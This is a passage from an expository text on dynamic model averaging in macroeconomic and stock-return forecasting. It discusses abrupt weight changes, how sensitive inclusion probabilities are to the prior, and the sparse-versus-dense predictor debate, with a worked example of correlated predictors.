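Chance is a less convincing explanation for changes as abrupt as that of the Treasury bill rate around 1980. Moving a probability from 5% to 95% requires the log odds to change by almost 6, about 30 times the standard deviation of a quarterly log ratio in the example. But a single extreme quarter can produce that change. If one regression misses by four standard deviations and another by two, the log ratio is (16 − 4)/2 = 6. An abrupt switch may therefore reflect how well two regressions forecast one unusual quarter. In this case a real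 change is plausible, since the Federal Reserve changed its policy sharply at about that time.

Forecasts are a better test of whether the changes in the weights were real than the probabilities themselves. Allowing those changes, by setting α = 0.99 instead of α = 1, reduced the forecast error in all six comparisons, by 5% to 12%. This suggests that some of the change was real, because allowing changes that were only noise should have made the forecasts worse. The gains do not show which predictors were involved.

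There is also little agreement between studies. The two inflation measures gave similar patterns one quarter ahead, but they measure nearly the same thing. Kalli and Griffin found almost the opposite pattern for survey expectations, as described earlier. Bernardi and colleagues found that short-term unemployment helped predict the GDP deflator from the financial crisis onward, whereas DMA had found unemployment useful mainly in the early decades. Each finding might be correct for its own sample and set of predictors, but together they give little support for a single history of what drove inflation.

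For stock returns, most of the inclusion probabilities in Beckmann and Schüssler's study stayed near their starting value of 0.5 until the mid-1990s, which means that the data up to then provided very little information about the predictors. Steel notes that model weights are usually much more sensitive to the priors than coefficient estimates within a given model are, so a forecaster should check whether an inclusion probability stays similar under a different prior before giving it an economic interpretation.

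### Few predictors or many?

Selection methods make the most sense if the economy is sparse, with only a few predictors that matter at any date. In a dense economy, many predictors each contribute a little, and dropping most of them loses information. Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri argued in 2021 that the apparent sparsity of economic data is often an "illusion." Fava and Lopes replied the same year in *The illusion of the illusion of sparsity*, which examines how much such conclusions depend on the prior.

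The inflation studies offer some support for both views. In forecasts one quarter ahead, DMA gave most of its weight to regressions with no more than three predictors, which looks like evidence of sparsity. But Koop and Korobilis (2009) gave every coefficient a prior variance of 100, so each extra predictor made a regression's early forecasts much less certain and lowered its weight. The high weight on small models therefore comes partly from the prior.

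In the 443-predictor test, the most accurate long-horizon forecasts came from settings that let excluded predictors keep some influence. This result fits a dense economy better than a sparse one. The success of equal-weighted forecasts of stock returns in Beckmann and Schüssler's study does too, since those forecasts use every predictor a little. But Bernardi and colleagues found that only a handful of predictors mattered for inflation, and their method forecast better than its less selective competitors.

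If different predictors matter in different decades, a regression with constant coefficients may need all of them, and the data will look dense even though only a few matter at any one date. The results of Groen and colleagues fit this explanation, because allowing for breaks greatly reduced the expected number of predictors.

Correlated predictors can also make the two views almost impossible to tell apart. Suppose two predictors have a correlation of 0.95, and the predictors and the forecast error each have a standard deviation of 1. In the sparse model the first predictor has a coefficient of 1, and in the dense model each has a coefficient of 0.5. The two models' forecasts differ by half the gap between the predictors, and the square of this difference averages 0.025. If the sparse model is correct, its log predictive likelihood is higher by only half of that, or 0.0125, per quarter on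 average.

Without forgetting, 196 quarters of data would favor the sparse model by about 12 to 1 on average, even if we knew all the coefficients. With α = 0.99, the expected log odds cannot exceed 1.25 (odds of about 3.5 to 1), and chance variation in the log odds is almost as large. With α = 0.95, the limit is odds of 1.3 to 1. So the forgetting that lets DMA follow a changing economy also leaves too little evidence to settle the dispute.
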